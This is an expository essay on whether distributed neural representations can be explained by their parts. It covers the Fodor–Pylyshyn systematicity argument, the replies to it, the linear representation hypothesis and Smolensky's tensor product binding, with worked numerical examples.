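# Can distributed representations be explained by their parts? The systematicity debate and mechanistic interpretability

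## What distributed representations are, and what it would mean to explain one by its parts

A distributed representation is a code in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in coding many items. Neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots, represent nearly everything they process this way. Training produces the patterns, which look to people like long lists of meaningless numbers. In the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists began to argue over whether such a pattern can have parts that combine systematically, as words do in a sentence, and whether describing the parts would explain what the network does. Researchers who study the internals of language models now face the same questions, with systems they can inspect and edit.

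Each unit holds a number, its activation, which it computes from the activations of the units that feed into it. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers another's activation, and training adjusts these weights. The activations of a group of units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. If the group sits between the network's input and its output, the vector is called a hidden state.

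The most obvious way for a network to represent things is to give each thing its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. Local representations are easy to build and read, but learning something about one thing doesn't change what the network predicts about similar things. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, only the chimpanzee unit's connections change, and the gorilla unit's stay the same. In a distributed representation, chimpanzees and gorillas are similar patterns over the same units, so changing the effects of the chimpanzee pattern also makes the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. Hinton and colleagues count this automatic generalisation among the main virtues of distributed representations, but concede that the same effect causes interference when the network has to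 keep unrelated facts apart.

A distributed code may or may not have parts that each stand for something. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note that shares its title with the older chapter, illustrates this with four colours and four shapes. A local code needs sixteen units, one per coloured shape. Eight are enough if four units stand for colours and four for shapes, so that a red square is represented by switching on the red unit and the square unit. Four are enough if each coloured shape gets an arbitrary binary number, such as 0110 for the red square and 1011 for the red circle. Both of the smaller codes are distributed, because they spread each item over several units and reuse each unit for several items. But only the eight-unit code has a part that stands for red. With the four-unit code, explaining how a network treats red things would mean going through them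 one at a time.

Language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector at any point is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes how much a token should draw on each earlier token, then adds transformed copies of the earlier tokens' vectors to that token's vector in those proportions. The rest of the layer is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the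 model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each token therefore has one hidden state per layer, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

### What "compositional" can mean

A system behaves compositionally if it gives correct outputs on new combinations of familiar parts. Its representations are compositional if its inner states have constituents, parts that each stand for a part of what the whole represents. An explanation is compositional if it accounts for what a system does by its parts, what each contributes and how they are arranged. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this way of explaining a system as the distinctive feature of mechanistic explanation. It applies to pumps and hearts as well as minds.

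These do not always go together. A café vending machine, for example, might hold a ready-mixed bottle for every pairing of drink and milk, with the bottles numbered at random. A customer presses 37, which nobody has pressed before, and gets chai with oat milk, as listed on the front. The machine's behaviour therefore covers new combinations. But no part of "37" stands for oat milk, and the machine's working parts do not explain the oat milk either, because the motor and coil only drop bottles, and bottle 37 already contains the whole drink.

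The staff behind the counter use paper slips with one box for the drink and one for the milk. A trainee has learned the fifty most common slips by sight, each as a whole, and is stuck when a slip has a pairing outside the fifty. The representation has constituents, but the behaviour does not extend to new combinations. The two boxes don't explain the trainee's successes either, because the trainee never uses them separately. The coffee grinder can be explained very well by its parts (hopper, motor, blades), although it does only one thing and represents nothing.

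The vending machine has a counterpart in a test from animal psychology, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) describe in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. The animal sees two red shapes and must choose the other pair that matches, two blue shapes rather than a red one and a blue one. Psychologists took success as a sign of reasoning about sameness until further experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied the items in a set were, without reasoning about relations. The trainee's counterpart is a system with several modules, where one module may have well-structured states but a later module without such structure can spoil the result before it reaches the output. Vegner and colleagues therefore divide systematicity, the property that a system able to handle "John loves Mary" can also handle "Mary loves John", into a behavioural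 and a representational form. Success on a behavioural test is good evidence of representational systematicity only if nothing but structured representations could have produced it, which is hard to guarantee. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, make the same distinction and measure the two separately, using prompts for behaviour and analyses of hidden states for representations.

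### Concepts as vectors that add up

If a hidden state does have parts, the simplest proposal is that they add up. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a vector of its own, and the hidden state is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. Write e(c) for the vector of concept c. Then

h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy case with two dimensions. Let e(dogs) be [2.0, −0.3] and e(jump) be [0.6, 1.8]. The vector for "dogs jump" is then

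[2.0, −0.3] + [0.6, 1.8] = [2.6, 1.5]

The total resembles neither of the two vectors added to make it, but both can still be recovered. If we multiply the first number of a vector by 1.8 and the second by −0.6, then add the results, we get 1.08 − 1.08 = 0 for jump. For dogs we get 3.60 + 0.18 = 3.78, and for the total we get 4.68 − 0.90 = 3.78 again. The weights 1.8 and −0.6 therefore detect dogs whether or not jump is present. The weights 0.3 and 2.0 likewise detect jump whether or not dogs is present.

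This works because there are two dimensions for two concepts. If there were a third concept, with an arrow in a new direction, no detector for one concept could exactly cancel both of the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates the assumption that a model stores concepts as a sum of vectors from the assumption that a linear detector can recover each concept. The difference matters in practice if models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

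Most versions of the hypothesis also allow for degrees. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, multiply each vector by a weight for how strongly its feature is present, so a text mainly about dogs gets a longer dogs vector than one that mentions them in passing. The hypothesis's scope is less settled, with a strong form that covers every feature a network uses and a weak form that covers only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that the weak form is hard to refute, and they are right, because finding a feature that doesn't fit doesn't disprove the claim that some features do. They argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only relative to a particular model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a set of test data.

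### The binding problem

Even where every concept has its vector, a plain sum leaves something out. The vector for "cats chase dogs" would be

e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs)

and the vector for "dogs chase cats" would be the same three vectors in a different order. Order makes no difference to a sum. The two sentences therefore get one and the same vector, and no detector of any kind can tell them apart afterwards. Language is only one place where this hurts. McCoy and colleagues point to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and Wattenberg and Viégas to a duck perched on a capybara, which would have the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck.

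The binding problem is how a network records which pieces of information belong together. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it for visual scenes using two lists, a feature code that records which features occur anywhere in the scene and an object code that records which objects do. The object code determines the feature code, but different sets of objects can share a feature code. For example, a red square with a blue circle has the same feature code as a blue square with a red circle. If those two scenes are the only possibilities and are equally likely, someone who knows the feature code still needs exactly one bit of information to tell which objects are present. Huang and colleagues measure binding by how much of this remaining uncertainty a hidden state removes. A hidden state that is only the sum of vectors for red, blue, square and circle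 removes none of it.

Transformers face this problem too, even though they keep a separate vector for each token. Attention heads add information about earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones, so the vector at the full stop after "cats chase dogs" may carry something about all three words. To continue correctly from there, the model has to preserve who was chasing whom, in that vector or another.

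One way to tell the two sentences apart is to keep adding concept vectors, but to use one vector for cats-as-subject and another, unrelated one for cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models work this way, since the model would need an independent vector for every word in every position. The number of vectors alone doesn't rule this out. Ten thousand words in twenty positions would need 200,000 vectors, which a large model might have room for, although the number of positions grows quickly when clauses nest inside clauses. The more serious problem, which Zhang and McCoy (2026) also raise in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, is that this scheme fails to capture how the concepts are related. If cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have nothing in common, what the network learns about one need not carry over to the other, just as with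 separate units for chimpanzee and gorilla. A better solution would build the vector for the pair from a vector for cats and a vector for the subject position, using a rule that works for any word and any position. Tensor products, a way of multiplying vectors, supply one such rule.

### Taking a network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the insides of a trained network to work out how it computes its outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a reverse-engineering approach in which researchers divide the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does and how the components interact, and then test those hypotheses. They want to explain the network in the same way as the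 coffee grinder.

In this field, a feature is a property that a model represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activations, like the dogs arrow above. They often look for features by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off hidden states. The dogs detector was a probe made by hand. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or that the property is one of the code's own parts. Olah notes that a probe for red would succeed even on the local code for coloured shapes, by adding up the four units for red things, although that code has no feature for red.

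Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses some piece of information. They edit a hidden state and check whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. A common intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two slightly different inputs, then runs it again on one of them, replacing the activations at a chosen place with those from the other input. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) explains that if the output shifts, that place affects the prediction, directly or indirectly.

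A circuit is a set of components or features that, together with their connections, carries out an identifiable computation. The word originally meant connections between features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that later work extended it to attention heads and other built-in components. The paper urges caution about this broader use because a single head often responds to several unrelated features, which makes the circuit's boundary unclear.

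These tools let researchers argue about particular vectors in particular models rather than about networks in general. When a language model answers correctly about both cats that chase dogs and dogs that chase cats, do its hidden states have one part for the cats and another for their position? If so, do those parts and their arrangement cause the right answer, or are they only a convenient description of a computation that works differently?

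## The systematicity argument against neural networks

Anyone who can understand "cats chase dogs" can also understand "dogs chase cats". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn argued that this is strong evidence against connectionism, the then-fashionable programme of modelling thought with neural networks, as a theory of the mind. They wrote about minds, but their reasoning applies to any system that reliably handles new combinations, so it also bears on what researchers should expect to find inside a language model.

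Both sides held that a mind has inner states that represent the world, and both accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that the brain is a network of neurons. They pointed out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that pass on signals and switch at a threshold, yet it handles its data like any conventional computer. They denied only that the representations themselves interact as connectionists described, by exciting and inhibiting one another.

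Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Thought is productive, systematic and inferentially coherent.
2. Representations with constituents, together with operations that respond to how the constituents are arranged, explain these properties, and nobody has another explanation.
3. Neural networks, taken as theories of how representations interact, have neither the constituents nor the operations.
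4. So a network theory that keeps to its own principles does not explain thought.
5. A network can have both if it implements a symbol system, but then the symbol system explains the thinking, and the network only explains how the symbol system is built.
6. So a network theory either fails to explain thought or merely describes an implementation of a symbol system.

### The three properties of thought

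Thought is productive if there is no limit in principle to how many different thoughts a person can have. A finite brain could manage this only by building thoughts from a limited stock of parts, using rules it can apply repeatedly. Connectionists could reject the premise, since nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts. Rumelhart and McClelland, two leading connectionists, noted how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed such difficulties on limited memory and replied that other sentences with repeated embedding are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. Adding tape gives a Turing machine more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the connections that do the computing. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred not to rest their case on an idealisation, so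 they turned to systematicity, a property that even a strictly finite mind can have.

A traveller with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, and this property of their linguistic ability is called systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals don't have such gaps either. They bet, without experimental evidence, that no one would find a creature able to pick out the picture with the square larger than the triangle but unable to learn to pick out the reverse.

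Systematically related sentences are also close in meaning, and Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that a word must contribute roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Paul Smolensky, the cognitive scientist who became the main defender of networks in this debate, had suggested that a concept's representation changes with context and that the variants share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn's counterexample was the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows if "slower than" refers to the same relation each time, but if it refers to relations that only resemble each other, something else has to guarantee the conclusion, and Smolensky had not said what.

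Inferential coherence is systematicity in reasoning. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". A network could have one of these abilities without the other. It could even draw the inference from premises with three or five parts but not from those with two or four.

### What counts as a constituent

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations have constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on the constituents' meanings and arrangement. Second, its operations apply to representations because of their form. For example, a single rule can derive P from any expression of the form P&Q, whether P is one letter or a long formula. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant both conditions to hold physically, so that something in the brain corresponds to each constituent and the arrangement of these physical counterparts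 causes the behaviour.

They give a recursive recipe for this correspondence. Let F[P] be the physical state that encodes the expression P. Then

F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])

where B is some physical relation between the two states, such as sitting on either side of a mark on a tape. The expression (A&B)&C then becomes B(B(F[A], F[B]), F[C]). The same relation joins A to B and joins the pair to C, so a mechanism that responds to B can work at any depth.

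In this argument, a "part" is a classical constituent. One representation is a classical constituent of another only if a token of the first (a physical occurrence of it) is present whenever a token of the second is. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, defines this with two conditions. What the part stands for must belong to what the whole stands for, and the token of the part must be part of the token of the whole. The written word "girl" is a classical constituent of "John loves the girl" because nobody can write the sentence without writing the word. The vector [2.6, 1.5], which stood for "dogs jump" in the toy example above, has no classical constituents. A detector can recover dogs from it, but no units hold the dogs vector [2.0, −0.3] while the network is in that state.

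Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two small machines that both get from A&B to A. One writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The other is a network with three nodes, labelled "A&B", "A" and "B", in which the first node excites the other two. The expression A&B on the tape contains the expression A, whereas the network's A&B node is only wired to its A node. The label "A&B" has parts, but it belongs to the diagram, so relabelling the nodes would not change how the network runs, while changing the symbols on the tape would change what the other machine does. Since the A&B node has no parts, its presence gives no reason to expect a C&D node, or to expect such a node to excite C.

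### Why sets of features do not help

Connectionists proposed that a network could represent "John loves Mary" by switching on a set of features, {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, much like the scheme with separate vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. The members of this set look like constituents.

Fodor and Pylyshyn found several faults with representing a sentence as a set of features such as John-subject and Mary-object. Many subsets match no part of the sentence. For example, {John-subject, Mary-object} is missing the verb, and "John" and "Mary" alone are not a phrase. The binding problem also returns in longer sentences. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have the same features: John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates and Sally-object. One could add finer features, such as one for being the subject of loving Mary,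 but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about as many twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. Even the finer features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

The most important objection for systematicity is that the features are atomic, meaning they have no internal parts. The labels "John-subject" and "John-object" share a word, but the units they name are no more closely related than the units for John-subject and has-a-handle. A network can therefore have the first without the second, which leaves unexplained why everyone who can think of John as the lover can also think of him as the loved. One could give the features parts, so that John-subject consists of a John part and a subject part. Fodor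 and Pylyshyn regarded this as conceding the argument, because the parts would then stand in the same relations as the parts of a classical symbol. Smolensky's tensor products are an attempt to give features parts without turning them into classical symbols.

### Why they thought distribution changes nothing

The networks in these examples use one unit per item, whereas most connectionists were interested in distributed codes. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this difference was irrelevant. A pattern over a thousand units can represent "John loves Mary" as a whole even if no part of the pattern has a meaning of its own, as in the four-unit code for coloured shapes.

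Some connectionists held that individual units do have meanings, and that the pattern for cup, for example, includes a unit for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this confuses definition with constituency. Being a bachelor entails being unmarried, but "unmarried man" is not a part of the word "bachelor". Likewise, breaking the concept of a cup into features does not show whether the representation of "John loves Mary" contains a representation of Mary.

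This shows that a distributed code can lack constituents. Step 3 needs the stronger claim that it must lack them, or at least that it explains systematicity no better than a local code does. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, finds their argument for this claim in one sentence of a footnote, where they remark that nothing relevant changes if each node is really a pattern over a cluster of units. Lormand reads them as imagining one cluster for "Mary loves John" and another for "John loves Mary". Having the first cluster doesn't ensure having the second, just as having one node doesn't ensure having the other.

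That is a fair point about separate clusters, but in most distributed codes the patterns share their units. A network that can produce the pattern for one sentence then already has every unit it needs for the other. It still needs weights that let it produce both patterns, but Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think that this problem lacks a general solution. As Lormand concludes, they never dealt with the networks that most threatened their argument. Lormand still defends their conclusion, arguing that networks which succeed will turn out to use structured symbols somewhere. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object to step 3 more directly. They argue that connectionists had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so it was wrong to assume that connectionists did without such representations.

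### The Turing machine objection

Chalmers argues that the reasoning, as stated, proves too much. It assumes that no network with a local code can have compositional representations, and that it makes no difference whether a code is local or distributed. Every code is one or the other, so it follows that no network can have compositional representations. But everyone in the debate accepts that a network that implements a Turing machine can have them. One of the two assumptions must therefore be false, and Chalmers suspects the second.

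Fodor and Pylyshyn mention this exception, saying that one can of course combine a network with structured symbols by using the network to implement a Turing machine. Chalmers objects that nothing in their argument justifies the exception. He compares them to a scientist who claims to prove from general biochemistry that life cannot arise on any planet and who, when someone mentions the Earth, replies that the proof covers all the others. Any change to the proof that allows for life on Earth might also allow for life on Mars. Likewise, whatever exempts a network that implements a Turing machine may also exempt networks that don't implement a classical system.

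Chalmers thinks the repair concerns which units a network uses to represent a concept. In a local code each concept has a fixed unit, which leaves the binding problem unsolved. A Turing machine can write the same symbol on different squares of its tape, and a network that implements one will represent that symbol with different units at different times. Other distributed codes also have this freedom, because they can vary the pattern for a concept according to its place in the sentence. Chalmers claims only that distributed networks can have this freedom and that networks with a local code lack it, not that it is sufficient.

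There is another way to read the argument, as a claim about every system that isn't classical:

1. A system without classical constituents cannot have compositional representations.
2. Only classical systems have classical constituents.
3. So only classical systems, including networks that implement them, can have compositional representations.

On this reading, the exception for Turing machines is no longer arbitrary. Chalmers objects that the first premise begs the question, and that the many pages Fodor and Pylyshyn spend on particular kinds of network would be redundant. The second objection is weaker, because those pages can serve to rule out rival explanations. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend the first premise by arguing that classical constituents explain systematicity and that no other explanation was available. This is a respectable way to argue, but a single working alternative would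 overturn the conclusion.

Chalmers also disputes the word "merely" in the dilemma's second half. Even if networks handle sentence structure by implementing classical symbols, they need not implement a classical theory of perception, memory, categorisation or motor control, where compositional structure seems to matter less. He imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or accept that their theories only implement behaviourism. The cognitive psychologists could have answered that conditioning was real but that a theory of the mind had many other things to explain.

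If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a trained network that handles new combinations without arbitrary gaps will have states with classical constituents, and its computations will depend on them. A network without such constituents should have gaps like those of a phrase book. To confirm these predictions, researchers would not have to find stored rules, because a classical machine can have its rules wired in, and only the symbols it works on have to be explicit. A dependably systematic network with no classical constituents at any stage of its processing would refute step 2.

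### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

Step 2 also faces the objection that classical constituents may not explain systematicity either. Fodor and Pylyshyn reason that if English has sentences of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and if "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" must both be sentences. This inference depends on the assumption that the same phrases can fill both positions. Consider a small language in which the subject must be John or Bill, the verb must be "loves", and the object must be Mary or Sally. Its four sentences all have constituents, and a machine could process them by rules that respond to their structure. But the language is not systematic, because it includes "John loves Mary" without including "Mary loves John".

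A classicist can add the assumption that names may appear in either position, but a connectionist can equally add the assumption that networks come with both nodes. Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, compares the argument with similar ones from the history of science. He concludes that connectionism as such does not explain systematicity, but that the argument sets an unexpectedly high standard for explanation. Classicism doesn't meet that standard either. Astronomy illustrates the standard. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, Mercury and Venus stay near the sun in the sky only because Ptolemy added a separate assumption tying their motions to the sun's. In Copernicus's system, they have to stay near it because their orbits are smaller than the Earth's. The classicist's assumption about names is a separate addition like Ptolemy's. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Cognitive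 Representations*, suspects some misdirection, perhaps unintended, in which readers see the account with atomic representations fail but don't apply the same scrutiny to the classical account.

This objection limits what researchers can conclude from finding constituents in a network, though it doesn't strengthen the case for networks. To explain why a network can process both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", they would also need to show that the same representation of John can fill either role and that later computations process it the same way in both.

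### How systematic thought is

Some critics attack step 1 instead. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, cites substantial evidence that young children lack strong forms of systematicity when they begin to learn a language, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had cited evidence that children never treat noun phrases differently in subject and object position. *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* argues that people have only limited systematicity, rather than the full kind that a classical system would provide.

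Other supposed exceptions depend on the mental ability in question. Few people who can believe that Kim sees a tree could also believe that a tree sees Kim. Hadley therefore restricts the claim to thinking and understanding. Anyone who understands "Kim sees a tree" can understand "A tree sees Kim" well enough to see that it describes something impossible, and perhaps to imagine a cartoon of it.

Other critics hold that thought is systematic by definition. They say we would not credit someone with the thought that Mary loves John unless that person could also think that John loves Mary, so psychology has nothing left to explain. Lormand answers by inventing "pseudothoughts", states just like thoughts except that they lack such counterparts. The definition may settle what we call these states, but it doesn't explain why people regularly have thoughts and never have mere pseudothoughts. Evolution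 wouldn't directly explain this either. It might equip an insect with four separate states for warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water, but people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, and evolution could hardly have produced them one at a time.

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defends the challenge against those who deny that thought is systematic or say that the claim is unclear. He does this by making the notion precise. As Hadley glosses an earlier definition of McLaughlin's, a thinker is systematic if its architecture causally ensures that it can think that a stands in relation R to b exactly when it can think that b stands in R to a. Systematicity in this sense concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, not which ones it finds plausible or ever actually has.

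The defence is convincing for ordinary cases like loving and chasing, and those cases are enough to require an explanation. It is less convincing as evidence that systematicity holds without exception. If people acquire systematicity gradually, or have it only to a degree, exact symbols lose part of their advantage over mechanisms that approximate them.

### Whether systematicity has to be necessary

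Fodor and Pylyshyn said that building a systematic network would not be enough, since a connectionist must also describe a mechanism that ensures that every mind is systematic. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin pressed this demand in a 1990 reply to Smolensky, which Chalmers quotes. They were prepared to suppose that Smolensky could wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa. But they argued that he could just as well wire one that represents aRb if and only if it represents zSq, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. They held that it is a law that minds are systematic, so a theory must explain why systematicity is necessary, and an example only shows that it is possible.

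Chalmers replies that Fodor and McLaughlin are looking at the wrong counterfactuals. A network with different wiring might not be systematic, but the same is true of a human brain, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. If systematicity is a law, it has to hold when the same kind of mind develops under different conditions. A complete connectionist theory would have to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and show that networks acquire this property from any reasonable starting state and environment. Chalmers thought that connectionists had identified such a property but had not shown that networks would acquire it, because psychologists understood development so poorly.

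Hadley adds that, if the demand is applied fairly, classical systems and neural networks meet it equally well. Symbols on a tape do nothing until an algorithm reads and rearranges them, so their systematicity is necessary only given that algorithm. A network's systematicity is necessary in the same sense, given suitable weights. Natural selection could have produced either the algorithm or the weights. Hadley grants that classical constituents provide a more transparent explanation, because one can see how an algorithm would reorder them, but the most elegant explanation need not be the true one. Fodor and McLaughlin also made a separate causal claim, that constituents can have effects only if they are physically present.

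The demand for necessity is a good standard for any explanation of systematicity, but it gives no reason to prefer classical systems. Chalmers could not say whether an explanation of systematicity in brains would meet it, because nobody can raise the same mind again under different conditions. But researchers can train an artificial network repeatedly, from different random starting weights and on different selections of data, and check each time whether it handles the combinations left out of training and whether the same internal property explains its success.

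## How tensor products let a vector hold a structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists the task of giving a feature such as John-subject a John part and a subject part. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation (TPR), encodes a structure as a vector. It multiplies each element's vector by the vector for its position, then adds the products. Smolensky sketched the TPR in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) and proved its main properties in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

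### Binding by multiplication

To build a TPR, one first describes the structure as a set of pairs. Each pair joins a filler, which is an element of the structure, to a role, which is the position it occupies. In "cats chase dogs", cats fills the subject role, chase the verb role and dogs the object role. Every filler gets a vector, and so does every role. To bind a filler to its role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector and sets out the products in a table, with a row for each filler number and a column for each role number. This table is the outer product, or tensor product, of the two vectors. Finally, one adds up the tables for all the pairs. If f₁ fills role r₁, f₂ fills r₂ and so on, the whole structure is the matrix

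M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₖrₖᵀ

where the raised T marks a vector laid out as a row.

Take "cats chase dogs" without its verb. Let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). With each inner bracket holding one row of a table,

cats as subject = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

dogs as object = [[0, 3], [0, 1]]

sum = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

The reversed sentence, "dogs chase cats", comes out as [[3, 1], [1, 2]]. Adding only the animal vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences. Adding the role vectors too would still give both sentences the same sum, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same whichever animal does the chasing. The tensor product distinguishes the sentences because it multiplies each animal's vector by the vector for its role before adding the results.

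In a network, each entry of the matrix is the activation of one unit, which multiplies the activations of one filler unit and one role unit. Ordinary units only add up their weighted inputs, so Smolensky used special units that multiply. In an older theory of memory, Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units when both are active. This rule would store the same matrix as the connection weights between role units and filler units.

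A TPR can use different sets of roles, and the choice affects which structures it can distinguish. Suppose a network has to hold the strings ab and cd at once. With the roles "first letter" and "second letter", the sum contains a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters, so the strings ad and cb would produce the same sum. Roles such as "just before b" and "just before d" avoid this confusion. But roles based on neighbours can also cause confusion. If a letter's role consists of the letters on either side of it, aaa and aaaa contain the same set of pairs. The hypothesis that a network uses a TPR is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the roles.

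### Unbinding and crosstalk

Unbinding recovers a filler from the matrix. It multiplies each row, number by number, by a vector chosen for the filler's role, then adds up the products in that row. For the matrix [[1, 3], [2, 1]], the subject vector (1, 0) returns (1, 2), the vector for cats, and the object vector (0, 1) returns (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

With these role vectors, unbinding just means reading the right column. The subject column works like a register, which is storage reserved for one variable. Smolensky shows that most earlier networks for structured data were special cases of this kind. NETtalk, for example, learned to pronounce English from seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of units for each letter position. Such a network has no place for an eighth letter, and what it learns about a letter in one position doesn't carry over to the others.

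Smolensky therefore wanted roles to be distributed patterns too, which can overlap. Change the object vector to (0.6, 0.8), which points partly in the same direction as the subject vector. Dogs as object becomes [[1.8, 2.4], [0.6, 0.8]], and the sentence becomes

[[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]]

Neither column is now cats or dogs. Reading with the subject vector returns (2.8, 2.6), which is cats plus 0.6 of dogs. This contamination is crosstalk. Its size depends on how much the role vectors overlap. When one reads role i with its own vector, the filler of role j intrudes with the weight

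(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding. Here that is 0.6 / 1.

The information is still intact, and the crosstalk comes from reading the matrix with the wrong vector. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with subject and 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 with object, so reading with it returns (2.8 − 1.8, 2.6 − 0.6) = (1, 2), which is exactly cats. The corresponding vector for the object is (0, 1.25), which returns (3, 1), exactly dogs.

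Smolensky proves that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and each role has only one filler. The proof takes one line. If uᵢ gives 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role, then in

Muᵢ = f₁(r₁ · uᵢ) + f₂(r₂ · uᵢ) + … + fₖ(rₖ · uᵢ)

every term vanishes except fᵢ. One can also swap the two sides and ask which role dogs fills. If dogs fills several roles, the answer is the sum of their vectors.

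A TPR has constituents in a looser sense than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. When the network is in the state [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]], no group of units holds the vector for cats, but a fixed operation retrieves it without error. Fodor and McLaughlin were objecting to constituents of this kind when they claimed that only physically present constituents can have effects.

### When roles outnumber dimensions

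A space with N dimensions can hold at most N linearly independent role vectors. In the earlier example, subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). If the verb role is (0.6, 0.8) and chase is (5, 0), then chase as verb is [[3, 4], [0, 0]], and the full sentence is [[4, 7], [2, 1]]. To read out the subject correctly for every choice of words, a vector must have a dot product of 1 with subject and 0 with both object and verb. Only (1, 0) meets the conditions for subject and object, but its dot product with verb is 0.6, so no vector meets all three. Applied to the full sentence, (1, 0) returns (4, 2), which is cats plus 0.6 times chase.

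In a large space, crosstalk can be small even if it can't be zero. Smolensky considers role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in N dimensions. The average size of the overlap between two of them is about

√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

or 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.025 for 1,000. If all the intrusions added up without ever cancelling, they would be as large as the correct filler after about 13 bindings in 100 dimensions and about 40 in 1,000. Smolensky calls this estimate very conservative, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. A network that only has to choose among known words can also tolerate some error. The code therefore degrades gradually as one adds bindings, whereas a set of registers works perfectly until it is full and then has no place for the next item. Superposition makes the same trade for features.

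### Trees and the growth of the vector

"John knows that cats chase dogs" has a sentence inside a sentence, so it needs roles within roles. Linguists often draw sentences as trees in which every node splits into a left and a right branch. A word's role is then the path that leads to it. In the tree for "cats chase dogs", if cats is on the left and "chase dogs" is on the right, chase has the path right-left and dogs has the path right-right. One way to get a vector for a path is to take the tensor product (⊗) of the vectors for its steps. Dogs in this position becomes dogs ⊗ right ⊗ right, which is a three-dimensional table.

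Operations on trees then become simple operations on vectors. Extracting the right branch means removing the first step from every path that begins with "right" and deleting everything else. Smolensky shows that multiplying by one fixed matrix does this to the whole tree at once, whatever words it contains. Joining two trees means putting "left" at the front of every path in one and "right" at the front of every path in the other, then adding the two vectors. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn's relation B, joining works the same way at any depth, although the parts do not stay separate.

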